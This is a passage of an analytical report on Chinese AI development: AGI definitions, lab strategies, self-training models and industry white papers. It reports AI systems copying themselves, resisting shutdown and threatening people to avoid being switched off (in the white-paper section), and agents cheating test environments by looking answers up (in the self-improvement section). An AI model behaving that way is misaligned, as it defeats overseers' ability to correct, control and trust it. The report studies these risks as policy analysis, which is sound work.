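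### Is Gao consistent?

Nothing Gao said in Hong Kong strictly contradicts the 2021 paper. He and his co-authors did not ask for a pause, and they also wanted to restrict systems that act on their own goals. Gao was listed last of the seven authors, a position often given to the senior researcher, and may not have written or endorsed every sentence. He may also have changed his mind in the five years since the paper.

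But his 2026 rule depends on identifying dangerous systems in time, and the paper gives strong reasons to doubt that anyone can. It argues that early tests can't establish how an AGI will behave later, and that safety measures must come before the critical point at which AI can design AI. In 2021 that point seemed distant. At the Hong Kong session, panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. By the paper's reasoning, this strengthened the case for caution, yet Gao now put less emphasis on caution than he had before.

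His exception might also be broader than it sounds. A model that helps build a more capable successor could be said to go beyond its original design. If regulators read the rule that way, it would cover much of the frontier research that Amodei wants to slow, and the two men would differ less than the headlines suggested. If regulators applied the rule only after a model had visibly changed its own goals, it would restrict almost nothing until the danger had arrived. Gao's published remarks don't make clear which reading he meant.

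### How scientists reach policymakers

Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, and Xue advises the State Council. These positions matter because Chinese officials rely on academics for technical knowledge and news of foreign debates. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents to study one case, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit.

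In the late 2010s, only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about advanced AI. The subject became more respectable in China in 2023, when senior Chinese figures attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and joined a global statement on the risk of extinction. Britain and the United States then founded AI safety institutes, and foreign governments began to look for a Chinese counterpart. Experts with international connections could now propose such an institution to Beijing as a way to take part in international discussions of AI safety, without having to persuade every official that AI might kill everyone.

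The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research groups under the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the development side. The association's prominent figures are Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

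The association's English and Chinese names also differ in word order. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes a "research network" for "development and safety", the same order as in the Party formula.

In mid-2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models, though some of its members did so separately. Its leaders claimed government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

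Its influence on domestic policy is harder to detect. Singer and colleagues suggested that a speech by Xi in early 2025 might reflect the group's thinking, and proposed July's World AI Conference as a test of whether concrete commitments would follow. That September's safety framework did include more on loss of control, and its acknowledgments listed research laboratories and universities. But both it and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework were voluntary. By then the scientists had drawn attention to catastrophic risk, but binding Chinese rules still did not include the powers to license and halt development that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had asked for in *Science*.

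## How Chinese laboratories define AGI and when they expect it

A few Chinese companies and state institutes say they are building AGI, and if China ever created a power to halt dangerous AI development, it would apply mainly to them. They mean different things by AGI. Some expect general intelligence to come from larger language models. Others want agents that learn by acting in an environment, as animals do, or machines modelled on the brain. Their predicted dates for AGI are hard to compare without knowing which kind of machine each speaker means.

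### Scaling up language models

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad) build large language models. The models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, and a model that does this well across a wide range of writing has to pick up facts, grammar and some reasoning. The companies are betting that bigger models with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities, including some that nobody specifically trained.

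*姚顺雨在混元的取舍* ("Yao Shunyu's trade-offs at Hunyuan"; Dong Daoli, 2026) reports a talk that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, gave at Tsinghua University on 18 November 2026. Yao recalled trying to improve a model with 13 billion parameters using examples from ReAct, his method for making a model alternate between reasoning and acting. The results were so poor that he doubted his judgment as a researcher, but he later realised that the model may have been too small. Tencent's team has since tested some designs at several sizes before using them in a large training run, because an idea that fails in a small model may work in a big one, and vice versa.

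After this comes reinforcement learning, which can reward correct answers as well as the ones people prefer. In GRPO, DeepSeek's version, the model answers the same question several times, and the trainers compare each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose it tries a maths problem eight times and succeeds twice. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above the average, so training reinforces them, and the wrong ones score 0.25 below, so training discourages them. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only sometimes, and a reliable way to check the answers.

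According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie sees three "mountains" between today's models and AGI: long tasks, systems of agents that run themselves, and self-improvement. Tang compares a current model to a knowledgeable adviser who answers one question at a time, and the model he wants to an employee who can work towards a goal for weeks. His example is a hacker looking for a flaw in a program, who has to read the code, build a test environment, try different attacks and rule out false alarms. An AI might be less talented than the best hackers, but thousands of copies of it can work around the clock. At the next stage, the copies would divide up the work like a company, with some agents planning and others checking results or allocating computing power.

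This definition is based on office work. A system could get over all three mountains and still be unable to cook a meal, so it would not count as AGI under some of the definitions below.

DeepSeek is vaguer. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) quotes the company's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which describes it as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Neither that line nor Liang Wenfeng's "Our destination is AGI" defines the term or gives a year.

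Yao said at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that so many Chinese companies follow the same route because people in China still prefer safer problems, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams are confident of mastering it within months. Far fewer want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. If AGI requires a breakthrough of that kind, skill at catching up will help less than it has so far.

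### "Small data, big tasks"

Zhu Songchun is taking a different approach. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Johnson says the institute, which has support from the city and two national ministries, aims to build "general intelligent agents" with humans' core cognitive abilities.

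Zhu's slogan is 小数据,大任务 ("small data, big tasks"). Zhu wants an agent that learns a great deal from little experience, whereas a language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and then mostly answers what people ask it. The agent needs a real or closely simulated environment in which it can act and see the results, and it needs a reason to act. A hungry child who has found biscuits in one cupboard will try the others, and learns about doors and shelves along the way. Zhu's agents are supposed to have needs and motivations that make them explore in a similar way and so learn cause and effect, instead of only the patterns in other people's descriptions.

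He calls this approach 价值驱动, "value-driven". Hannas and colleagues interpret the term politically, as developers giving the AI values that motivate it to explore and also keep its conclusions in line with the Communist Party's needs. But 价值 can mean worth or usefulness as well as moral value, and any agent needs some measure of what is worth doing. One Chinese report they cite describes the simulated agents as having "emotions, needs, motivations, and cognitive abilities", which sounds more like psychology than ideology. The two meanings are compatible, since an institute that can choose an agent's motives can choose politically convenient ones.

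Other state-backed projects also pursue 具身 ("embodiment"), or giving AI a body. Fudan University set up an institute for "trustworthy embodied AI" in 2025. Its definition of human-like AI requires a system to interact with its environment, follow human values and keep evolving, so a chatbot could meet Tang's definition of AGI without meeting Fudan's. In April that year, Shanghai's government listed embodied intelligence among the subfields of AGI, along with scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

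At Tsinghua, Yao answered a question about robotics start-ups by asking whether a technical approach can keep benefiting from more computing power. More chips won't help, he said, if its data and training methods can't make use of them. A robot learning in a real kitchen benefits little because it can only gather experience as fast as it can move, whereas thousands of copies of a simulated kitchen can run at once. However, an agent trained in simulation may also learn the simulator's mistakes.

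### An AI testbed in Wuhan

The most ambitious attempt to combine these ideas is in Wuhan, a city in central China. It began as two projects:

- In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" that would bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. It runs partly on a computing centre that reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, and it uses Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles images and sound as well as text.
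- In November 2022 a Peking University group founded a second institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a 3D model of a city, where large numbers of artificial agents interact. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads the multi-agent laboratory at Zhu's Beijing institute, described a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could test a policy and see its long-term effects before imposing it. Zhu also mentioned using the simulator to monitor population flows and give early warning of problems.

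Hannas and colleagues think the two projects form a path to AGI. As companies and public services use AI, it gathers information about everything people do. This makes the AI more capable, so the city can use it for more tasks, which produce more information. The system would learn from a working city, unlike a model trained on old web pages. They expect Beijing to extend it nationwide if it succeeds.

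The published numbers show that companies in Wuhan use AI, but not that the AI is becoming more general. To show that, the developers would need evidence that what the system learns in one setting, such as a factory, helps it in a different one, such as a clinic. The simulator's agents also behave as its designers think people behave, so an AI that learns from them may be learning the designers' theory of society, a problem Zhu's slogan doesn't solve. Real data can correct some of this, but officials can't run the same city twice to check whether the forecast was right.

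Some of the evidence for a national AGI plan again depends on translation. Hannas and colleagues translate the platform's aim, 自主可控通用人工智能, as "autonomously controllable AGI", but the description of Zidong Taichu as part of a "full-stack domestic" system suggests that the phrase means general-purpose AI free of foreign suppliers. They also cite an institute's promise to be 立足武汉, 辐射湖北, 服务全国 ("based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country"), which is weak evidence because a local company in almost any industry could say the same. The case for Zhu's part of the programme is stronger, because he has openly pursued AGI in the strong sense.

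### Starting from the brain

Brain-inspired research is an older interest, and Hannas and colleagues say it has been linked to AI in China since 2014. Wu Zhaohui, the former vice-minister of science who called for several routes to AGI, has described a version in which researchers would study how people process information, build a "virtual brain" on those principles, and connect it to biological brains through brain-computer interfaces. The human would supply perception and the ability to learn how to reason, and the machine would supply storage and computing power.

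In theory, copying the brain could produce general intelligence without anyone having to discover it from scratch, because the brain already has it. But researchers would need to know which features of the brain matter, and copying the wrong ones would produce a slow, complicated computer. With Wu's combined system, if a person and a machine can do any intellectual task together, it isn't obvious whether the machine itself has AGI, or how anyone would date AGI's arrival.

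### Wu Yongming's road to superintelligence

Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), Alibaba's chief executive, gave the clearest statement of a company's long-term aim at its cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He called AGI 确定性事件 ("a certainty") but only a starting point (李, 2025, *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*). He said Alibaba's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI) that can improve itself and surpass humans in every respect.

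He described three stages, which appear in full in the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025):

1. **智能涌现, "emergence of intelligence".** AI learns from humanity's written knowledge and develops general reasoning.
2. **自主行动, "autonomous action".** AI uses tools and writes code to carry out tasks that people set. Wu said that this was the current stage.
3. **自我迭代, "self-iteration".** AI learns directly from the physical world, builds its own training systems and redesigns its own models until it surpasses people.

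Wu distinguished the last two stages by the data AI learns from. He argued that current models mostly learn from human summaries. A car company's AI, for example, is given survey results about what drivers want, but with all the data from the cars themselves, it might design a better car than any committee could. His route begins with language models and ends close to Zhu's, with AI learning from the world. Progress would also depend on how fast Alibaba's customers connect their factories, cars and shops to AI, a service that Alibaba sells.

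Wu gave no year for AGI or ASI. His main date was 2032, by which he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy as in 2022, or about 26 percent more each year. That is a large expansion, but it looks more like the plan of a growing utility than that of a company expecting machines to transform the world economy within a few years. The figure doesn't rule out faster progress in AI, because more efficient chips could do much more work with the same energy.

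Six weeks later, on 7 November, Wu spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), his three stages were now the emergence of intelligence, AGI and ASI, and the industry was just entering the second. In September he had called better coding a necessary step on the path to AGI, which implied that AGI was still ahead. No invention in those six weeks explains the change. Wu seems to have renamed the stage of tool-using agents "AGI", unless the reporter simplified his remarks.

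The Hangzhou speech surprised foreign observers. ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence. Johnson cited Wu's words as evidence that the Party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But Wu was speaking for Alibaba, to developers and customers, and whether such ambitions amount to a national race is a separate question.

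### Models that train their successors

By late 2026 the companies were talking less about AGI and more about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu gave the most detailed account in a September stock exchange notice, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes. In it, the company announced that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion after costs by selling new shares and convertible bonds. It also defined 完全自训练, "fully self-training", as training the next generation of its GLM models in environments built by the previous generation.

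The older model helps build its successor in three ways. It produces training data by playing against itself, running programs to see whether they work and judging other models' answers. It also turns real-world work into practice tasks, attempts them, writes programs to check the results and tests whether each task can be solved. This would supply the suitably difficult problems that reinforcement learning needs. Finally, the older model helps improve the software its successor will train and run on.

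"Fully" is an exaggeration. People still spot-check the data, and according to the notice, the model will "assist" with the software and "gradually" take part in the upgrades. The checks are important because the same model may write both a task and its marking scheme. If it misunderstands the task, the marking scheme may reward a wrong answer, and the next model will learn the mistake.

Dong reports that Tencent's researchers described a related problem in a public question session on Reddit on 21 November. They said the hardest part of training agents over many steps was loopholes in the test environments. An agent might look up an answer online instead of working it out, so the team keeps revising the list of websites that agents can reach. A company that leaves more of this work to models will need some other way to detect when the models cheat.

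One participant asked whether Tencent's Hy4 model could produce its own successor unattended. The team replied that the necessary abilities were at an early stage and that it had built internal tests to measure them. Earlier, at Tsinghua, Yao wanted models to help with specific jobs such as making data, checking experiments and rewriting code. Tencent has used Hy4 to improve the software for training a smaller model. Dong points out that automating research shows recursive self-improvement only if each round of gains also makes the next round more effective.

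*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, sets a similar condition. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, an AI carries out improvements that people designed. At higher levels, it chooses how to upgrade itself, and later what new information or experience it needs. At the highest level, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. Zhipu's plan meets the condition about successors, but it probably belongs near the bottom of the scale because people designed the overall procedure.

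The paper gives no timetable. It predicts that software will advance through the levels more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and acknowledges that the cost of developing and testing new models might exceed the benefits. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was harsher in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, calling the idea that AI will start generating ever better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argued that such a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The need for testing is a serious obstacle, but the hardware condition seems too strict. Human researchers have repeatedly built better models on the chips they already had, and an AI that did the same would be improving itself, at least until it ran out of ways to build better models on those chips.

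*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and also a source of new risks for human oversight.

### A timetable with few dates

Laboratory leaders seldom attach a year to AGI. The table adds the dated forecasts from scientists and survey respondents to the companies' statements.

| Speaker | What would have to exist | Year |
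|---|---|---|
| Wu Yongming, September 2025 | AI with human-like general cognitive abilities | None given, but "certain" |
| Wu Yongming, November 2025 | The stage after the emergence of intelligence and before ASI | Now beginning |
| Tang Jie, 2026 | AI that can do long tasks, organise itself and improve itself | None given |
| Authors of *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* | Early AGI prototypes in core industries | 2030 |
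| The same authors | AI that surpasses the human brain | 2049 |
| Respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey, 2021 | "Strong AI", covering both AGI and superintelligence | 2050 was the most popular choice |
| Authors of *The Last AI Built by Humans*, September 2026 | AI that keeps refining the methods for improving AI | None given |

The forecasts of 2025, 2030 and 2050 can't be meaningfully averaged because they seem to be about different things. Wu's November version of AGI seems to need little more than agents that can act, while a survey respondent who chose 2050 may have been thinking of a machine far beyond any human, so both could be right. The 2030 forecast concerns prototypes, which a company could announce long before it had a dependable product.

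Some definitions also come from journalists. The Standard's report on Tang's plans, *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*, defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intellect. That is much more demanding than being good at long projects, and Tang's own list of obstacles is a better guide to what Zhipu will try to build. The firm dates in Zhipu's announcements are for spending. It plans to spend the money from its July share sale by the end of 2027 and the money from September by 30 June 2028.

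### How seriously the companies take superintelligence

Wu's speech and the paper on the last AI built by humans suggest that at least some Chinese technology companies are interested in superintelligence, and not only in AGI as a better product, although ChinaTalk describes their usual language as cautious and focused on practical uses. Zhipu has also committed about 60 percent of its September funds, or HK$23.5 billion, to the next GLM models, self-training and computing infrastructure. The same money pays for chips that the company needs to serve customers, so 量子位 overstates the commitment when it presents the whole amount as a bet on recursive self-improvement.

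The companies' published work on safety is much less ambitious. Wu's Hangzhou speech is optimistic about how people will live with superintelligence. He compares ASI to electricity and imagines each person having the equivalent of 100 graphics chips working for them. He doesn't consider whether a system that redesigns itself would continue to follow instructions.

Tang does more about safety, at least in his stated plans. In July he made "ultimate security governance" one of the four "engines" of Zhipu's research, with constraints that should grow stronger as its models do. 字母榜 says he added it because AI will need limits once it surpasses human intelligence. But the spending plan reported by 量子位 sets aside 15 percent for business expansion, investments and acquisitions, and no separate amount for safety.

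Tencent said that Hy4's abilities in biology were well below the high-risk threshold it had set for itself, and that it had removed data on exploiting software flaws from the model's training, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*. Speaking in Hong Kong in November 2026, Yao warned that the cyber abilities of AI models, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. He said that companies with open models had a particular duty to take this seriously. Tencent both chose the threshold and reported the result, so outsiders have to trust it on both. Even without the removed data, a model that is good at programming might work out how to exploit a flaw.

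These precautions are meant to stop people from misusing a model. They wouldn't reveal whether a model would resist correction, a risk that Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does try to cover. The companies seem to take superintelligence seriously as something to build and to tell investors about, but their published precautions are mostly for the models they sell now, though they may do more in private. Still, a company that expects its models to design their successors has a strong reason to show how it would stop them, and Zhipu's promise of stronger constraints doesn't explain how it would do so.

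### Chips, shares and the price of ambition

Zhipu has made its boldest statements about AGI around the times it was raising money. In June 2026 it said it would use money from a planned Shanghai listing to pursue AGI, and one of its technical leaders told reporters, "Our mission is to obtain AGI", according to The Standard's *After Anthropic shutdown, China's Z.ai closes frontier gap*. On 9 July it sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion. Two days later Tang told staff in a memo that "anything short of the summit is failure" and that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains. 字母榜 reads the memo as explaining how Zhipu would spend the new money.

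Investors had paid HK$1,588 a share in July, nearly 14 times the price at which Zhipu went public in January. The company was earning far less than its American rivals, and JP Morgan didn't expect a profit until 2028. Buyers at that price were counting on profits years away, which gave Tang a reason to describe the distant future. By September the price of new shares had fallen to HK$714, and critics had said Zhipu was only good at the later stages of training. A plan for models that train themselves addressed both the fall in price and the criticism.

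Tang may still be sincere. A company has to be more careful in a stock exchange notice than in a memo, because investors can hold it responsible for misleading statements. That may be why the notice describes models as "assisting" with upgrades while the memo refers to the summit. The notice is the better source for what Zhipu will do by 2028.

Tencent and Alibaba can fund their research from other businesses, so they promote their visions of the future differently. Wu said that superintelligence would need vast computing centres and that perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world could provide them. He then described Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. Yao called for a "long-term AGI organisation" in China at a company event in Beijing in June 2026, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI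 Push*. Local authorities co-hosted the event and senior city officials attended, so a promise to build something lasting in China suited the audience.

Scarce chips also affect what the companies say in less obvious ways. In its September notice, Zhipu called the supply of good computing power relatively favourable and said it needed money now because new capacity takes time to install. On 18 November, Tencent told investors that newly tightened limits on advanced computing would affect every Chinese developer and might delay its next model. Both accounts could be accurate, since the limits had changed in between, but each company also had a reason to describe supply as it did. Zhipu was raising money to buy computing power, and Tencent was preparing investors for a delay.

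Shortages can also force a technical choice that then looks like a matter of principle. A developer on Reddit asked Tencent why its models had about 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Moonshot were moving towards 3 trillion or even 5 trillion. The team replied that a well-made smaller model could beat a larger one and cost less, but elsewhere in the session it promised that the next model would be significantly bigger. Dong cannot tell from these answers how much of the restraint was voluntary.

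The same uncertainty applies to self-improvement. When chips and experienced researchers are both scarce, it makes sense to have models do more of the research. But each experiment uses computing power, so a model that proposes a thousand experiments is of limited help to a company that can run only ten. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the South China Morning Post that Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but that the limits "do still bite". A model that was better at choosing which ten experiments to run would help more, and Tencent's team would need to see that ability, among others, before leaving Hy4 to work alone.

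## Industry white papers and blue books

White papers (白皮书) and blue books (蓝皮书) survey an industry and usually end with an outlook. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is a leading publisher of such surveys on AI, many of which it calls 研究报告 ("research reports"). Tencent and Alibaba have their own institutes, Tencent Research Institute and AliResearch. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publishes ten AI trends each January. Blue books are typically annual volumes with chapters by different experts, and Social Sciences Academic Press in Beijing publishes many of them.

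### Who stands behind the reports

The copyright page is often the best clue to who had an interest in a report. CAICT shares the copyright in *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a report on AI agents for businesses, with the security company 360. The company therefore helped describe a market where it might sell more security software.

The intended readers are officials and managers. CAICT offers *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), on computing services, as a reference for policymaking and industry practice. Foreign forecasts also reach officials in translation. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), the industry ministry's other research group, translated the World Economic Forum's *2025年十大新兴技术* (2025), a list of ten emerging technologies, and said it hoped to help the "relevant departments".

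These reports quickly repeat state phrases. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 promised an intelligent economy and society of 人机协同、跨界融合、共创分享 (human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and shared creation and benefit). Peking University quoted the whole sentence in the summary of its 2025 report on the digital ecosystem, and CAICT repeated it in January 2026. The preface to *Blue Book on the Development of AI for Social Sciences and Humanities* (Chen and Wu, 2026), a Fudan University volume, begins with a letter from Xi to the university.

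Some phrases circulate between companies, government plans and industry reports. Technology companies were already calling products "AI-native" when the State Council called for 智能原生 ("AI-native") businesses in its plan. CAICT then credited the State Council with first proposing to cultivate them, used the term as a chapter heading, and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as examples. A phrase that appears in ten reports may therefore have only one source, and counting the reports would exaggerate how many people reached the same view independently.

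### A white paper from beginning to end

CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (January 2026) is a fairly typical survey of the whole AI industry. More than a third of its 67 numbered pages are about technology.

| Part | Approximate length | How far ahead the predictions look |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | 2 pages, unnumbered | "Short term" and "medium to long term", without years |
| Market figures | Less than 1 page | 2025, the year just ended |
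| Technology | 26 pages | Mostly 1–3 years; one market forecast for 2030 |
| Applications | 11 pages | No years |
| Standards, investment and testing | 13 pages | No years |
| Safety | 9 pages | No years |
| International cooperation | 6 pages | "Long term", without years |
| Outlook | Just over 1 page | No years |

The January report reduces the usual policy preamble to a clause saying that China attaches great importance to AI. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), on agents for government offices, begins more traditionally, with the Party, the state and two policy documents. Most of the official language in the January report comes later. Its chapter on cooperation opens by citing Xi twice, along with the premier Li Qiang and the State Council, on the idea that AI should be an "international public good".

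CAICT estimated that China's core AI industry exceeded 900 billion yuan in 2024 and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion in 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) confirmed the second figure in August, but it also cited CAICT. The ministry's standards committee was still drafting a standard on what counts as the AI industry, so the definition behind the figure was also unsettled.

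**Technology.** CAICT wrote that making models bigger was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. It observed that Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group had all built models with about a trillion parameters without a leap like the one OpenAI made with its reasoning model o1. By November, ByteDance and Moonshot were reportedly moving toward much larger models, so they either disagreed with CAICT or had other reasons to build them.

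CAICT's most precise forecast is that the electrical power used by the world's top computing clusters might grow 4.2-fold a year for the next three years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3. CAICT deserves credit for the interval, which few forecasts in this kind of writing include. But at 4.2-fold a year, a cluster that uses one gigawatt would use about 74 gigawatts after three years, or about 30 even at the bottom of the interval. OpenAI's plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres was already extraordinary. In the same passage, CAICT identified energy as the main constraint on larger clusters, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend could last three years.

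Most of the industry examples are successes. A steel company's model for predicting how far metal spreads during rolling improved to 83 percent accuracy. A petrochemical company cut routine manual operations at an ethylene plant by 90 percent. CAICT acknowledges, however, that many companies find AI hard to adopt or adopt it only superficially. To address this, it recommends its own "roadmap" for adoption, published in 2024.

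CAICT divides AI risks into "real" risks, such as invented court cases in a lawyer's brief, and "frontier" risks. It gives about a page to the frontier risks. It cites a Fudan University team's finding that 11 of 32 models could copy themselves, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being switched off in 7 of 100 tests. It also reports that in 84 percent of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened people to avoid being shut down.

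The following pages cover international meetings, laws, voluntary commitments and technical defences such as watermarks and filters. Many of these would do little about a model that copies itself. CAICT and an industry alliance had organised a safety pledge signed by 22 companies, and CAICT also runs a safety benchmark with more than a million test items. It therefore has some interest in presenting more pledges and testing as the answer to AI risk, though many independent researchers also want outside testing.

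**Recommendations and outlook.** CAICT spreads its recommendations across the chapters instead of collecting them in one list. They range from better training data for robots to mutual recognition of AI products among the BRICS countries. In the outlook, CAICT returns to 通用人工智能, which here clearly means AGI, and expects several uncertain "singularities" (奇点) on the way to it. The plural suggests a series of turning points, none of which CAICT dates. It also concedes that AI safety has unsolved problems even in theory. The text ends with 防范失控行为, "guard against loss-of-control behaviour".

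### A blue book and a company report on AGI

The People's Daily Online Research Institute compiles an annual blue book on the "intelligent internet" and released the third in July 2026. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) mostly reports the book's figures: more than 1,500 large models, 602 million users of generative AI and more than 30,000 basic-level smart factories. The book predicts that China will advance from "digital intelligence" to "physical intelligence", and that specialised applications will be the main commercial direction.

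ZD Insights, a Chinese technology research firm, covered AGI directly in a September 2025 report. Comparing the two shows how much a subject's treatment depends on the product.

The term "AGI" does not appear in People's Daily Online's account of its blue book. ZD Insights (2025) devotes a page to definitions of AGI from Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei. It then charts when AGI might arrive, with years from 2026 to 2045, and names five people, all Western: Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt and Elon Musk. The chart shows Chinese readers what prominent people abroad expected, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of Chinese expectations, and treating it as a Chinese forecast would count these Western forecasts twice.

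People's Daily Online describes agents as a way to make money from AI. CAICT and 360 go further in their report, saying that agents are changing from efficiency tools into the "core engine" of a business and making more decisions themselves. They address the risks of this in a chapter on keeping agents stable and secure.

People's Daily Online's account does not mention employment, and none of the five chapters by CAICT and 360 is about it. The January report has no chapter on jobs either, although CAICT looks forward to a wave of "unicorns", companies worth a billion dollars, with only a few staff. In *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), on AI in manufacturing, CAICT pictures factories that run in the dark with almost no human intervention. It puts the necessary combination of models, simulations and agents three to five years away. The safety framework of September 2025 had already warned that labour was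 losing value. CAICT describes the same change as efficiency and leaves open what happens to the workers.

**Loss of control.** The People's Daily Online launch story does not mention loss of control, but such a story leaves out most of a long book, so the omission shows only what the publisher wanted to promote. ZD Insights lists 目标函数进化 ("evolution of the objective function") as one of several techniques for recursive self-improvement. An AI whose objective function evolves is changing its own goals, which Gao Wen later wanted to restrict. ZD Insights presents this as just another technical route.

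### The 2025 trends a year later

BAAI's annual lists are a better test of this kind of forecasting because the same institution returns to the same subjects. It released its 2025 list on 8 January 2025, covering the scaling law, foundation models, embodied AI, super applications and AI safety, according to Liu (2025) in *A Comprehensive Understanding of the Top 10 AI Technology Trends in 2025*. Zhang (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence, World Models are New AI Trends in 2025*, adds world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, and synthetic data, which is computer-generated training data.

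A predicted trend is hard to prove wrong unless someone says what would count as failure. The table below judges five of the trends by a fairly modest standard, whether what they predicted was in regular use by the end of 2025. The evidence comes from CAICT's January 2026 report and BAAI's next list, which Bo (2026) describes in *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势*. The sixth prediction, which Tsinghua AIR made before 2025, was that the year would be the "ChatGPT moment" for driverless cars.

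| Prediction for 2025 | Test | Position in January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | Humanoid robots do routine commercial work | Mostly teaching, research, performances and reception | Not met |
| World models | Used routinely outside research | CAICT calls them "budding" | Not met |
| Synthetic data | Developers routinely train on it | Its share is rising, especially for robots and driving | Probably met |
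| Super applications | One AI app gives access to many services | BAAI says this is still taking shape | Not met |
| AI safety | Developers publish their safety practices | 18 companies had done so in July 2025 | Met |
| Driverless cars | Cars that need no driver in set areas operate commercially | CAICT says they do | Met |

Three out of six is a decent score, but it depends heavily on the tests. The embodied AI prediction would pass easily if the field only had to attract investment and attention, since China had built 30 robot training grounds by the end of 2025. The "ChatGPT moment" prediction would probably fail if it required millions of people to start using driverless cars within months. Tsinghua AIR also forecast that 10 percent of new cars in 2030 would be able to drive themselves at this level, which is a much better prediction because it can be checked against sales figures.

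BAAI repeated all three missed predictions in its list for 2026. It now expected humanoid robots to get beyond demonstrations that year, described world models as the "consensus" direction for AGI, and still predicted a super application. An annual list makes it easy to move a missed prediction to the next year. The predictions may still be right about the direction, which forecasters often get right long before the date.

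"Consensus" was also too strong a word. Zhipu and DeepSeek were still pursuing language models, and CAICT called world models only "one of" the core paths. BAAI offered its own world model, Wujie, as proof that the approach works.

### Why the bad ending is missing

The institutes also report problems, so a ban on bad news can't explain their cheerful tone. CAICT reported that Chinese models were clearly behind foreign ones in reasoning, and that American AI companies had raised $38.1 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with $3.67 billion in China. BAAI warned that AI was moving from hallucination to "systematic deception".

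Part of the explanation is how the institutes collect their evidence. For *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao, Ling and colleagues, 2025), the state news website Xinhuanet and a software testing centre invited companies to submit examples of AI in use. They wanted model cases for industry and experience to offer the government, so companies whose projects had failed had little reason to reply.

Launch events also influence what white papers say about the future. At the China Internet Conference in July 2026, where the organisers released a white paper on computing networks, one company representative said that people had moved from asking what AI can do to asking what they can still do without it (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Few sponsors would want a paper launched at such an event to include a chapter on how the industry might collapse.

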